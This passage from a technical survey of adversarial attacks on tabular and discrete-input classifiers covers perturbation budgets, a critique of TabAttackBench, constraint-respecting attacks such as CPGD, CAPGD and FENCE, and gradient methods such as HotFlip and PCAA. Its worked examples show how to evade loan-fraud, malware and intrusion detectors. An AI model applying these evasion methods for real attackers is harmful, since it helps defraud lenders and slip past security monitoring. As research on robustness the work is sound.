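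One of their choices makes each entry inversely proportional to the feature's correlation with the label. A feature with a correlation of 0.8 can then move eight times as far as one with a correlation of 0.1. LowProFool does the opposite and penalizes a change to the first feature eight times as heavily as the same change to the second.

The two methods use the same correlations for different aims. LowProFool is designed to hide a change from an expert, while Erdemir and colleagues want to train classifiers that withstand changes to the features that matter most. Their budget allows the largest changes to the features most likely to alter the true label, so a successful attack within it may not be a classifier error. In 2025, He and colleagues still listed non-uniform budgets as future work for their benchmark.

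### Measuring plausibility with Mahalanobis distance

Neither set of weights accounts for features that usually rise and fall together. Erdemir and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance, which does:

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) ≤ ε

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. If the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the formula reduces to the L2 norm.

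Suppose income and loan amount, each divided by its standard deviation, have a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05. Raising income and lowering the loan amount by one standard deviation each gives 3.16, because the two usually rise together. The L2 norm is 1.41 in both cases. The attack on the loan application at the start raised income and lowered the loan amount.

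Erdemir and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data, a tighter limit guarantees more likely changes. Real tabular data are often not Gaussian, and covariance misses nonlinear relationships. The formula also fails when some columns determine another exactly, because Σ then has no inverse. This happens with a full set of one-hot columns, which always add up to 1, so the analyst must drop a column or use a substitute for the inverse.

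Itzhakev and colleagues compare an altered record with genuine records of the class the model now assigns to it, because values that are normal among rejected applications may be unusual among accepted ones. The 2021 malware tests by Erdemir and colleagues give this idea some support. At most budgets, detectors trained using the covariance of harmless files alone performed closest to a detector trained with expert knowledge of which features an attacker could change.

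### Counting money instead of distance

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) measures changes by what they cost the attacker. An attacker with a budget of ε must satisfy cost(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original record and x′ the altered one. An attacker who wants a profit of at least τ must satisfy gain(x′) − cost(x, x′) ≥ τ.

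In the loan example, suppose a forged payslip showing 3,000 euros more income costs 500 euros. The applicant receives 10,400 euros and never repays it, for a profit of 9,900 euros. If the loan were only 400 euros, the same forgery would lose the applicant 100 euros.

Unlike a norm, a cost function can also assign different costs to increasing and decreasing a feature. Overstating income requires forgery, while understating it may only require leaving out a payslip. But someone has to estimate the cost of every change, and a low-cost change may still be implausible or alter the true label. The function also accounts for the risk of discovery only if the analyst includes it as a cost.

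### TabAttackBench

TabAttackBench, by He and colleagues, tests attacks designed for images on tabular data, without enforcing whole numbers, valid categories or relationships between columns. It covers eleven datasets with 5 to 105 features after encoding, on subjects including income, electricity prices, breast cancer and particle physics. Three of the datasets contain categories, which the benchmark one-hot encodes, and all numeric features lie between 0 and 1.

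The four models are logistic regression, a small neural network, and two transformers designed for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. The FGSM, PGD and Basic Iterative Method (BIM) attacks use an L-infinity budget; BIM is PGD without the random start. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack minimize the L2 size of the change. Random noise serves as a baseline.

Besides success, the benchmark calculates four scores, for which lower values are meant to indicate a less noticeable change:

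- Proximity is the L2 distance between the original and altered records.
- Sparsity is the share of features that changed.
- Deviation is the share of altered records that are outliers, judged by their Mahalanobis distance from the average record.
- Sensitivity divides each numeric feature's change by that feature's standard deviation and adds up the results.

None of these scores measures whether the true label stayed the same or how much money or effort the change would take. The table below shows the published results averaged over all 44 dataset-model pairs, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD.

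| Attack | Reported success | Estimated success on records first classified correctly | Proximity | Sparsity | Deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90% | 87% | 1.03 | 78% | 96% | 0.37 |
| BIM | 91% | 89% | 0.89 | 76% | 92% | 0.36 |
| PGD | 91% | 89% | 0.98 | 87% | 91% | 0.26 |
| DeepFool | 92% | 89% | 0.21 | 60% | 45% | 0.17 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 71% | 62% | 0.13 | 99% | 35% | 0.06 |
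| Random noise | 36% | 17% | 0.78 | 87% | 90% | 0.39 |

The reported success rates include records that the models misclassified before the attack. He et al. define an adversarial example as starting from a correctly classified record, but their formula counts every record with a wrong label after the attack. On jm1, a dataset of software defects, logistic regression was 80.75% accurate. The Carlini and Wagner attack changed the inputs by a distance that rounds to zero, yet its reported success rate was 19.25%, exactly the model's original error rate.

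The third column of the table corrects for this approximately, by assuming that all the original errors remained errors. These errors made up 22% of records on average, so the correction is small for the strongest attacks but halves the rate for random noise. In two other cases, the Carlini and Wagner distance also rounds to zero even though reported success exceeds the original error rate by 7 and 19 percentage points. The published results include no explanation for this.

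A budget of 0.3 lets every numeric feature move by 30% of its range, which is 30,000 euros of income for the loan applicant, so high success is not surprising. He and colleagues chose 0.3 because success most often stopped rising at that budget, but 0.07 was enough on the particle-physics dataset Higgs. DeepFool succeeded as often with about a fifth of the distance and half the outliers, so most of the change made by the L-infinity attacks was unnecessary.

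No model was consistently the most robust. FGSM's reported success rate on the income dataset was 30% against the small neural network and 90% against FT-Transformer, but on the breast cancer dataset it was 99% against the small neural network and 35% against FT-Transformer.

The weak result for the Carlini and Wagner attack probably reflects its settings. He et al. ran 10 gradient steps for each of 10 values of the constant c, far fewer than the original attack allowed. On phoneme, a speech dataset, the attack's success rate against logistic regression was 29%, again equal to the model's original error rate, while DeepFool's was 99.9%. Settings also explain why BIM's success against FT-Transformer on one dataset fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget grew. The drop disappeared when BIM took smaller and more numerous steps.

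Some of the scores are hard to interpret. For the Carlini and Wagner attack in the jm1 case, the results table lists 99.9% of features as changed, but the article's text gives 0%, and the total distance rounds to zero. The higher figure probably counts tiny rounding differences as changes. In the same case, 15.5% of the practically unaltered records were outliers, so even genuine data do not score zero on deviation.

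The reported sensitivity figures do not fit their formula. A feature between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so on a purely numeric dataset sensitivity must be at least twice the L2 distance. For FGSM against logistic regression on Higgs, the L2 distance is 1.29, so sensitivity should be at least 2.58, but the reported value is 0.18.

The benchmark also shows how encoding affects an attack. Against neural networks, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool changed at most 1% of the one-hot columns, while PGD changed about half. Probably almost no gradient reached these columns, and PGD's changes were left over from its random start. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 would undo about half of those random changes, and random noise also altered about half of all features on the income dataset. He and colleagues instead suggest that attacks avoid categories because a switch requires changing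 two columns, but that cannot explain the FGSM result, since FGSM moves every feature with a nonzero gradient by the full budget. A budget of 0.3 cannot complete a switch from 0 to 1, so the changed columns ended up with fractions that match no category.

He and colleagues combine the four scores with a harmonic mean, after rescaling proximity and sensitivity to between 0 and 1. They chose this mean so that a poor result on any one score would show. But a harmonic mean stays close to the smallest value, and low scores are good here, so one good score hides three bad ones. When FGSM attacked logistic regression on breast cancer records, it changed 99.8% of features and made every record an outlier. After rescaling, the four scores average 0.71, but their harmonic mean is only 0.22 because sensitivity was 0.07.

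## Keeping an altered record consistent with the rules of its data

Suppose a loan record lists 36 monthly instalments of 200 euros and a total repayment of 7,200 euros. If a gradient step raises the instalment to 210 euros, the total should become 7,560 euros. If it stays at 7,200, a simple check would expose the mismatch before the record reached the classifier. An attack can correct the total only if it includes the rule that links the three figures and a way to choose which of them to change.

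### Four kinds of constraint

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) divides the constraints on tabular data into four kinds. Mutability constraints determine which features an attacker can change. Boundary constraints set each feature's minimum and maximum values. Type constraints specify whether a feature is continuous, integer or categorical. Relation constraints link two or more features; for example, a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts.

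The 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues counts how many of its 53 papers deal with each kind, treating ranges and types as one group:

| Constraint | Example | Usual way to enforce it | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | date of birth | leave it out of every step | 33 |
| Range or type | age is a whole number from 0 to 120 | clip and round | 38 |
| Relation | total = instalment × months | penalty, recomputation or solver | 28 |

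Forty-four papers consider validity in some form, but only 13 cover all three rows of the table. Of the 13 gradient attacks adapted from image attacks, five start from DeepFool or the Carlini and Wagner attack, four from PGD, two from BIM and two from JSMA. The adaptations usually add either a step that restores validity or a penalty for breaking the data's rules.

### A language for rules

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues designed a small formal language in which users write down a table's rules, so that the same attack can work on any table. An expression is a constant, the current value of a feature, the original value of a feature, or two expressions joined by +, −, × or ÷. A rule either compares two expressions, using <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >, or requires a feature to equal one of a list of expressions. Rules can be combined with "and" and "or".

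| Rule in words | Rule in the language |
|---|---|
| The total is the sum of the instalments | total = instalment × months |
| Open accounts cannot outnumber all accounts | open accounts ≤ total accounts |
| An attacker can add network connections but not remove them | connections ≥ original connections |
| If a web address contains "http", it contains a slash | http count ≤ 0 or slash count > 0 |

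Real loans also charge interest. In the team's credit dataset, the instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the interest rate per period R and the number of periods T:

I = L × R × (1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

Borrowing 7,200 euros for 36 months at 1% a month costs 239.14 euros a month. The constraint language has no symbol for the powers in the payment formula, so a strict translation would write out the multiplication for each permitted loan term. The loan dataset has 94 limits on feature values, 19 fixed features and 10 relations. The botnet dataset has 324 fixed features and 360 relations.

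### Masking, clipping and rounding

Rules about a single feature are easy to enforce. An attack sets the gradient of a fixed feature to zero so that no step changes it. After each step, it clips out-of-range values and rounds values that must be whole numbers.

None of this repairs a relation between values, and masks can restrict values they don't cover. If the bank sets both the term and the total, the masks hold these at 36 and 7,200, so the instalment must stay at 200 even though no mask covers it. If the bank sets only the term, the attacker can change the instalment as long as the total changes with it.

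### Penalizing violations in the loss

Simonetto and colleagues introduced constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD) with their language. CPGD converts each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | the distance between a and b |
| a ≤ b | a − b if positive, otherwise 0 |
| a < b | the same, after adding a tiny constant to a − b |
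| a is one of several values | the distance from a to the nearest of them |
| rule 1 and rule 2 | the sum of their penalties |
| rule 1 or rule 2 | the smaller of their penalties |

CPGD then follows the gradient of the loss minus the sum of the penalties. In the altered loan record, the penalty is the distance between 7,200 and 36 × 210, which is 360. Adding one euro to the total reduces the penalty by 1, while taking one euro off the instalment, which partly undoes the attack's change, reduces it by 36. The outcome also depends on the gradient of the loss and on how the analyst scaled the features.

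Penalties also have trouble satisfying an equation exactly, and a total that is off by even a few cents still breaks the rule. As the violation shrinks, the gradient of this penalty stays equally strong, so the total tends to jump back and forth across the correct value.

CPGD includes only convex penalties in the gradient. A convex function has no separate dips where a downhill search could get stuck. The penalty for the loan rule is convex if the term is fixed at 36 months, but not if the attacker can also change the term, because the rule then multiplies two variable features. CPGD handles rules of this kind with a separate repair function after each step.

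CPGD's step size follows a fixed schedule, starting at a tenth of the budget ε and falling tenfold at regular intervals. When Simonetto and colleagues compared CPGD with its successor in 2024, they ran only ten steps and set the step size to fall after each one. If each step had its nominal length, steps of ε/10, ε/100, ε/1,000 and so on would let CPGD use only about a ninth of its budget.

### Recomputing dependent features

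The successor, constrained adaptive projected gradient descent (CAPGD), keeps the penalties and adds a repair step for equations. When a rule sets a single feature equal to an expression, CAPGD sets that feature to the value calculated from the rest of the record. The rule "total = instalment × months" changes the total from 7,200 to 7,560. If an expert had written the same rule as "instalment = total ÷ months", the repair would reset the instalment to 200 and cancel the gradient step. The way an expert writes an equation therefore affects which features the attack can control.

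Let x(k) be the record after k steps and η the step size. CAPGD computes the next record as follows:

1. It takes a step of size η along the gradient of the loss minus the penalties, then projects the result onto the budget. This gives a provisional record z.
2. It combines the move to z with part of the previous move: x(k) + 0.75 × (z − x(k)) + 0.25 × (x(k) − x(k−1)).
3. It projects this record onto the budget and repairs the equations, which gives x(k+1).

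CAPGD starts with a step size of 2ε and follows Auto-PGD's halving rule, applied to the loss minus the penalties. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised this value, or if it did not halve the step size at the previous checkpoint and the best value has not improved since.

Simonetto and colleagues state the 75% condition backwards in their prose, so the version above follows their formula. Their main equation also has x(k+1) where x(k−1) belongs, so the equation above follows their algorithm box.

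In a ten-step run, the checkpoints fall at steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. They are so close together that one step without an increase in the value is enough to trigger halving of the step size at the next checkpoint. After halving, the published algorithm continues from the current record, whereas Auto-PGD returns to the best one found.

CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. The original satisfies every rule, but a search that starts there may still get stuck among invalid records. The random start gives the attack another chance to avoid them.

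Because the repair comes last, it can push a record over the budget. Suppose the bank divides instalments by 1,000 and totals by 40,000. Raising the instalment by 10 euros changes its feature by 0.01, which uses up an L2 budget of 0.01. Correcting the total changes that feature by 0.009 and brings the distance to about 0.0135. The team's combined attack runs CAPGD first, then tries a search-based attack on the records where CAPGD fails. It therefore checks the record at the end of each attempt and accepts it only if it fools the classifier, obeys every rule and stays within the budget.

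### Changing related features together

An attack can also update related features together, so that the record stays valid throughout. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) groups such features into families and chooses a representative for each. At every iteration, the attack finds the feature with the largest gradient. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack moves the family's representative along its own gradient and recomputes the other members. If the new record is too far from the original, the attack halves the movement and tries again. If the feature belongs to no family, the attack changes only that feature.

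Suppose a network monitor records 10 connections carrying 5,000 bytes in total, an average of 500 each. If the number of connections is the representative and the attack adds two connections of 200 bytes each, the family becomes 12 connections, 5,400 bytes and an average of 450. FENCE can also maintain ranges, ratios, one-hot columns, fixed weighted sums and the order of a minimum, average and maximum. However, FENCE requires someone to define the families, representatives and update procedures for each new kind of data, while CAPGD requires only the rules.

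In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues designed an adaptive version of JSMA for network records. It can raise or lower features, and it repairs the record after each choice. It treats the transport protocol as a "primary feature", one whose value limits the values other features can take. Suppose a record describes a file transfer that uses the service TFTP over the protocol UDP, and the attack selects a change to FTP based on the gradient. FTP runs only over TCP, so the attack also switches the protocol to TCP, sets every feature that is invalid under TCP to zero, and limits later steps to features that are valid under TCP. If the new value is compatible with several protocols but not the current one, the attack switches to the compatible protocol with the best gradient score. All these extra changes count towards the L0 distance.

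### Projecting with a logic solver

Recomputing features one by one may not work when several rules share features, because changing a feature to satisfy one rule can break another. A logic solver instead searches for values that satisfy all the rules at once.

The solver may repair a record in a way that undoes the attack. In the altered loan record, it could validly raise the total to 7,560 or return the instalment to 200, but the second repair reverses the attacker's change. Changing the term would not help, because 7,200 / 210 is not a whole number. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues tried running PGD first and then a solver. Either the repaired records no longer fooled the classifier, or the solver found no solution within the budget, so the team developed CPGD instead.

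Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, let the solver change only some features of an altered record. They count how many rules each feature's current value satisfies, then free the features with the lowest counts, up to a chosen share, and hold the rest constant. Freeing few features helps keep the record misclassified but may leave the solver without a solution.

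The solver often failed to repair records that PGD had altered. The team suspected this was because PGD changes many features at once, while the solver can correct only a few. Their attack, Constrained Saliency Projection, selects one feature at each step using a score like JSMA's and moves it by a fixed amount in whichever direction helps the attack more.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) runs a version of PGD designed for tables before it calls the solver. This version multiplies each step by the feature's range, rounds whole-number features, and chooses the category with the largest gradient summed over the steps so far. The attack then runs repeatedly, each time freezing the feature that contributed least, so that the final record differs from the original in fewer features.

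If the result still breaks a relation, CaFA uses binary search to find the smallest share of features, up to 50%, that the solver must be free to change. The solver also receives the features' ranges and types and a limit on how much they can change. It does not receive the classifier, so a repaired record may be valid but correctly classified.

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) replaces the solver with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from data. The attack alternates between PGD steps and refinement. Each refinement step removes some of the predicted noise, then moves the record in the direction that most reduces the violation of the equations. The next PGD steps can reintroduce an error that refinement removed. The method can handle nonlinear equations that have gradients,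 but it does not guarantee that the violation reaches zero. In a two-dimensional test problem, refinement that began too far from the solution converged to the wrong point.

### Rules from experts and rules from data

Dyrmishi and colleagues found 19 papers that enforce relations explicitly, 14 of them through some form of projection. Researchers wrote the rules by hand in 14 of the 19 papers and extracted them from data in the other five. Thirteen papers, some of which also enforce rules explicitly, use indirect methods. Most of these train a generative model to imitate real records, on the assumption that its output will follow the same rules. The review cites a test in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules.

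Experts can overlook a rule, and the rule sets they write often include limits taken from data. For their credit dataset, Simonetto and colleagues limited each feature to the range between its smallest and largest values in the training records. If the highest income in those records were 900,000 euros, an applicant who earned 950,000 would count as invalid.

Learning relations from data carries the same risk. For their adaptive JSMA, Sheatsley and colleagues allowed a protocol and another feature to occur together if at least one training record contained both. They acknowledge that this rule can forbid combinations that are possible but absent from the data. A single faulty record can also cause it to permit an impossible combination.

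#### Valiant's algorithm

In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues used Valiant's algorithm, which starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that any training record violates. They first had to divide continuous features into intervals, which they did with a clustering method.

Suppose the training data contain four kinds of connection: remote logins (SSH) over TCP, address lookups (DNS) over TCP, address lookups over UDP, and clock synchronization (NTP) over UDP. The candidate rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS" fails for NTP over UDP, so the algorithm deletes it. Two rules survive:

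- The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP.
- The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

Together the rules forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, as intended. But if the data happened to contain no DNS lookups over UDP, the rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is NTP" would also be kept, and it would forbid those lookups even though they are ordinary connections.

A set of rules is sound if every record it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts every valid record. An incomplete set makes a classifier look safer than it is because it rules out attacks that could happen, while an unsound set makes the classifier look less safe than it is by counting impossible records as successes.

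Sheatsley and colleagues prove that, if the algorithm starts with every possible rule, the surviving rules accept only the training records. To let the rules generalize, they limit how many values of each feature a rule can list. They chose a limit of one because it gives the attacker the most freedom. In the network example, this limit leaves no rules, because both useful rules list two services and every rule that lists only one fails for some training record. An attack could then combine SSH with UDP.

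Ben-Tov and colleagues criticize these rules for accepting too many impossible records, and add that any other limit would take too long to compute.

The 2021 attack also limits its changes in ways meant to preserve a record's true label. If it alters a record of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, it must keep the packet rate within the range observed for denial-of-service attacks.

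#### Denial constraints

CaFA uses a database tool to find denial constraints, each of which lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. For example, if two loans have the same term, the one with the higher instalment cannot have the lower total.

To apply this rule, CaFA compares the altered record with real ones. Suppose the altered loan has 36 instalments of 210 euros and a total of 7,200. If a real loan has 36 instalments of 205 and a total of 7,380, the altered loan breaks the rule because its instalment is higher but its total is lower. Another real loan, with 36 instalments of 212 and a total of 7,632, sets an upper limit. The solver can therefore choose any total from 7,380 to 7,632, although only 7,560 (36 × 210) is correct. Such rules compare values but do not multiply them, so they can only approximate the equation.

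The tool keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the training data break it, so a few typing errors don't eliminate a useful rule. But if 100 rules each rejected an independent 1% of real records, together they would reject 63%. Comparing every altered record with the whole training set would also be slow. CaFA therefore ranks the rules, favoring those that are short, well supported by the data and rarely broken. It keeps the highest-ranked rules and, for each one, compares the altered record with a limited number of real records.

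Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate completeness as the share of real test records that the rules accept. For soundness, they take accepted records, change each to break a rule they know to be true, and count how often the learned rules reject the result. This test covers only rules that experts already know, so it cannot show whether the learned set is missing others.

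## Using gradients when the inputs are discrete

An applicant's employment status, a character in the text of a news story and a function call in a program cannot change by small amounts, but the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. An attacker can still use the gradient to roughly estimate the effect of each possible discrete change, or can optimize a continuous version of the input and convert the result back to a discrete one.

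### What the gradient predicts about a full step

In the loan application, the gradient of the loss is +0.45 for "employed" and −0.45 for "unemployed". Switching from "employed" to "unemployed" lowers the first column by 1 and raises the second by 1, so the gradient predicts a change in the loss of −0.45 − 0.45 = −0.90. The loss cannot fall that far, because it starts at 0.60 and cannot go below zero. The switch raises the score from 0.2 to 2.2 and lowers the loss by 0.49.

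Here the gradient gives the correct direction because the score is linear. In a neural network, the direction can be wrong too. Suppose the loss changes by t − 3t² when a feature moves a fraction t of the way from 0 to 1. The gradient at 0 is +1, which predicts a rise of 1, but the full step lowers the loss by 2.

Text classifiers have the same problem, even though they first convert each word into a list of continuous values called an embedding. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) points out that even synonyms can have embeddings that are far apart, so replacing a word may move the input well outside the region where the gradient is accurate.

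One remedy is to measure the gradient at several points between 0 and 1 and average the results, as Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) did for links in graphs. With enough points, the average equals the true change from switching the input. For a single switch, running the classifier on the switched input takes less computation, so averaging is worthwhile only when the attacker can process many candidate switches together.

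### Scoring every possible swap

HotFlip, an attack on classifiers that read text character by character, uses the gradient to rank full steps. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) estimate the effect of replacing one character with another as

estimated rise in loss = ∂J/∂x(new) − ∂J/∂x(old)

where J is the loss and the two terms are its gradients in the one-hot columns for the new and old characters. This is the calculation that gave −0.90 for the loan applicant. Running the classifier once forwards and once backwards gives the gradient for every column, and so a score for every swap. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, that covers 13,800 swaps, each of which would otherwise need its own run.

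HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, because all later characters shift by one place. It divides the total score by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps, so that long shifts do not score higher merely because they involve more swaps.

To make several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each step and recomputes the gradient for each, because one change can alter the effect of the next.

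In the 2017 tests, HotFlip attacked a neural network that sorted news stories into four topics, and was allowed to change up to 10% of the characters in each story. It made the network assign a wrong label with at least 90% confidence to more than 90% of the stories. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the network's label from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. The tests compared HotFlip with an attack that tried random characters, so they do not show how much HotFlip loses by estimating the effects of swaps instead of measuring them.

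HotFlip did far worse on a word-level classifier of film reviews. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement word to have the same part of speech as the original and a similar embedding. They found adversarial examples for only 2% of the correctly classified reviews, and attribute the low rate to these strict rules. Later attacks built for sentences allow more replacements and succeed more often.

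### When rounding erases progress

Many malware detectors use features that are 1 if a program contains a certain function call and 0 otherwise. An attacker can let these features take values in between, follow the gradient, and round the result.

Suppose a feature starts at 0 and each gradient step raises it by 0.2. If the attack rounds after every step, the feature returns to 0 each time, however many steps the attack takes. Rounding only at the end lets the feature reach 0.6 after three steps, which rounds to 1. CaFA avoids this problem similarly, by choosing a category using the gradient summed over all steps so far.

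*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) describes a random alternative, which rounds 0.7 up 70% of the time. In the example, 0.2 would have a 20% chance of becoming 1. If the gradient kept pointing upwards, the feature would have an 89% chance of switching within ten steps. But a step based on the gradient's sign moves important and unimportant features by the same amount, so random rounding would switch both equally often.

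Rounding each one-hot column separately can leave no category selected, as when (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) becomes three zeros. The attacker must instead set the largest column to 1 and the others to 0.

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) introduced versions of repeated FGSM with both kinds of rounding, and two attacks that move directly between permitted inputs. Bit Coordinate Ascent switches the one feature with the largest gradient at each step. Bit Gradient Ascent switches every feature whose gradient is at least the full gradient's L2 norm divided by √m, where m is the number of features. For a gradient of (3, 1, 0.5), the threshold is 3.20 / √3 ≈ 1.85, so only the first feature changes. Both attacks keep the highest-loss version they visit.

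*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) found that repeated FGSM evaded detection most often, ahead of these direct moves, and that the choice of rounding rule made little difference.

### When the best relaxed input is useless

Letting a discrete choice take values in between is called a relaxation. Even perfect rounding cannot rescue an attack if the relaxed problem has the wrong solution. Suppose a feature has two categories with weights p₁ and p₂ that add up to 1, and the classifier errs when

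p₁ × p₂ − 0.2

is positive. At (0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, so the relaxed attack succeeds. This is also the highest score it can reach. But the permitted inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both score −0.2. The attack has found that the classifier errs on an applicant who is half employed and half unemployed.

The attacker can avoid this by treating p₁ and p₂ as probabilities and using the average score over real inputs drawn with those probabilities, rather than the score of a mixture. In the example, the average is −0.2 for any probabilities, which shows that no attack on this feature can work. In general, the average score over permitted inputs can never exceed the highest score among them.

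Computing the average exactly is rarely feasible. For example, IPS, a network intrusion dataset that several of these studies use, describes each attack as a sequence of 20 logged events, each of 1,103 possible types, so the average would cover 1,103²⁰ sequences. Drawing a random sample takes little computation, but a tiny change in the probabilities either leaves the sampled category unchanged or switches it to another, which gives no useful gradient.

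### Gumbel-softmax sampling

The Gumbel-softmax method replaces the jump with a smooth function. For each category j, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes the noise g = −ln(−ln u), and sets

xⱼ = exp((ln pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ) / sum of the same expression over all categories

Choosing the category with the largest value of ln p + g, where g is the noise, selects category j with probability pⱼ. Lowering the temperature τ brings the result closer to a one-hot row. Suppose "employed" has a probability of 0.7 and "unemployed" 0.3, and their noise values are 0.1 and 1.2. The result is (0.44, 0.56) at τ = 1 and (0.07, 0.93) at τ = 0.1. Because the noise does not depend on the probabilities, the attacker can hold it fixed and compute how the loss changes with each probability.

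At a high temperature, the classifier again receives mixtures, which can include the half-employed applicant. A low temperature makes the inputs nearly valid, but the gradient then varies greatly from one draw to the next.

In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) used this method to train a separate network that chooses which words to change and what to change them to. Once trained, the network attacks new texts without testing each possible change. Their other method, Greedy Attack, uses no gradients. It masks each word in turn to find the most important ones, then tries every candidate replacement for each of those. For a 326-word film review, with five changes and 500 candidate words, this takes about 326 + 5 × 500 = 2,826 runs of the classifier. Yang and colleagues rated Greedy Attack's success rate as the highest of the methods they compared and Gumbel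 Attack's as medium.

### Following the expected loss

Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack (PCAA), from Xu, He and colleagues (2022), needs no training in advance. It searches for category probabilities that maximize

expected loss − λ × (the amount by which D exceeds ζ)

where D measures how far the probabilities have moved from the original record, ζ is the free allowance and λ sets the penalty. PCAA estimates the gradient by averaging over several Gumbel-softmax samples and takes repeated steps. It then draws 100 real records from the final probabilities and succeeds if any of them fools the classifier within the L0 budget. It repeats the process for several values of ζ.

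Xu and colleagues approximate the number of changed features with D, the sum of −ln q over the features, where q is the probability that a feature keeps its original value. The approximation is loose because a feature with q = 0.5 changes half the time and adds 0.69, while one with q = 0.01 almost always changes and adds 4.6. The penalty therefore discourages nearly certain changes, which may be one reason the attack needs so many draws and several allowances.

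The 2022 comparison tested PCAA against searches that select the most influential features and then try replacements. The table gives success rates and average running times for IPS and for Splice, a dataset of gene fragments with 60 features, each with five categories.

| Attack | IPS, 2 changes | IPS, 5 changes | Splice, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every combination on the selected features | 81.2%, 2,028 s | over 10 hours | 92.6%, 8.3 s |
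| Greedy, features selected by loss | 71.3%, 38 s | 91.2%, 43 s | 83.7%, 0.9 s |
| Greedy, features selected by gradient | 63.7%, 2 s | 82.4%, 5 s | 80.5%, 0.04 s |
| PCAA | 80.5%, 14 s | 96.6%, 15 s | 92.9%, 3 s |

When features had over a thousand categories, PCAA nearly matched exhaustive search in a small fraction of the time. With five categories, exhaustive search took 8 seconds, so PCAA saved little time. Selecting features by gradient was consistently the fastest and least successful method.

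### How hard the discrete problem is

Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best set of discrete changes is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as inputs grow. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target.

Suppose an input has four features with values 3, 8, 13 and 20, and an attacker can set any of them to zero. The classifier computes the squared distance between the sum of the features and 16, and errs only when that distance is zero. The attacker succeeds by keeping 3 and 13, but finding such a combination in a long list is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard. The squared distance is a convex function, so the difficulty comes from the discrete choices and not from a complicated classifier. The printed proof maximizes the distance where it should minimize it, but maximizing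 a convex function over on-off choices is also NP-hard in general.

The problem becomes easy if the attacker treats the gradient's linear approximation of the classifier as exact. Each position then has a fixed best gain, and the attacker changes the positions with the largest gains. These changes are optimal for the approximation but may work poorly against the real classifier.

Greedy search measures the actual effect of each possible change, makes the best one, and repeats. If the attacker's objective is submodular, meaning that the gain from allowing changes at a position never grows as other positions are opened to change, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase. This may still not be enough to fool the classifier. If an attack needs an increase of 0.5 and the best set of changes achieves 0.6, greedy search is guaranteed to achieve only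 about 0.38.

Lei and colleagues state that the objective is submodular for two families of text classifiers:

- A convolutional network, which applies filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's highest response. The windows must not overlap, the final weights must not be negative, the network must have no dropout or softmax layer, and the activation function must never decrease. The attacker may use only replacements that lower no filter's response.
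- A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The summary must be a single number, the weights on it must be positive, and the activation function must be concave and never decrease.

In the convolutional network, this happens because a new word raises a filter's output only by the amount that the filter's response to it exceeds the current highest response. Each earlier change raises that highest response, so later changes can add less.

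However, this argument works only if each word has a single possible replacement. Suppose four filters can add 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9 to the score. Changing word A can activate either the first two filters or the last two, depending on the replacement, while changing word B activates only the first and changing word C only the second. Changing A alone gains 2, changing A and either B or C gains 2.8, and changing all three gains 3.8. Adding C therefore gains 0.8 after A but 1.0 after A and B, so the objective is not submodular. The proof fails because it treats the difference between two maxima as the maximum of the differences. A standard result still guarantees that greedy search achieves at least half of the largest possible increase in this case.

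The recurrent result holds with several replacements, but it requires a concave activation and a single hidden unit. The common ReLU activation is not concave, and the recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 hidden units.

### Letting the gradient narrow the search

Greedy search is expensive because it tests every possible change. An IPS record has 20 × 1,102 = 22,040 possible single replacements. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, use the gradient to shorten the list. Their attack, orthogonal matching pursuit-based greedy search (OMPGS), works as follows:

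1. It computes the gradient for every category of every feature in the current record.
2. It shortlists the few changes with the largest gradients, regardless of sign.
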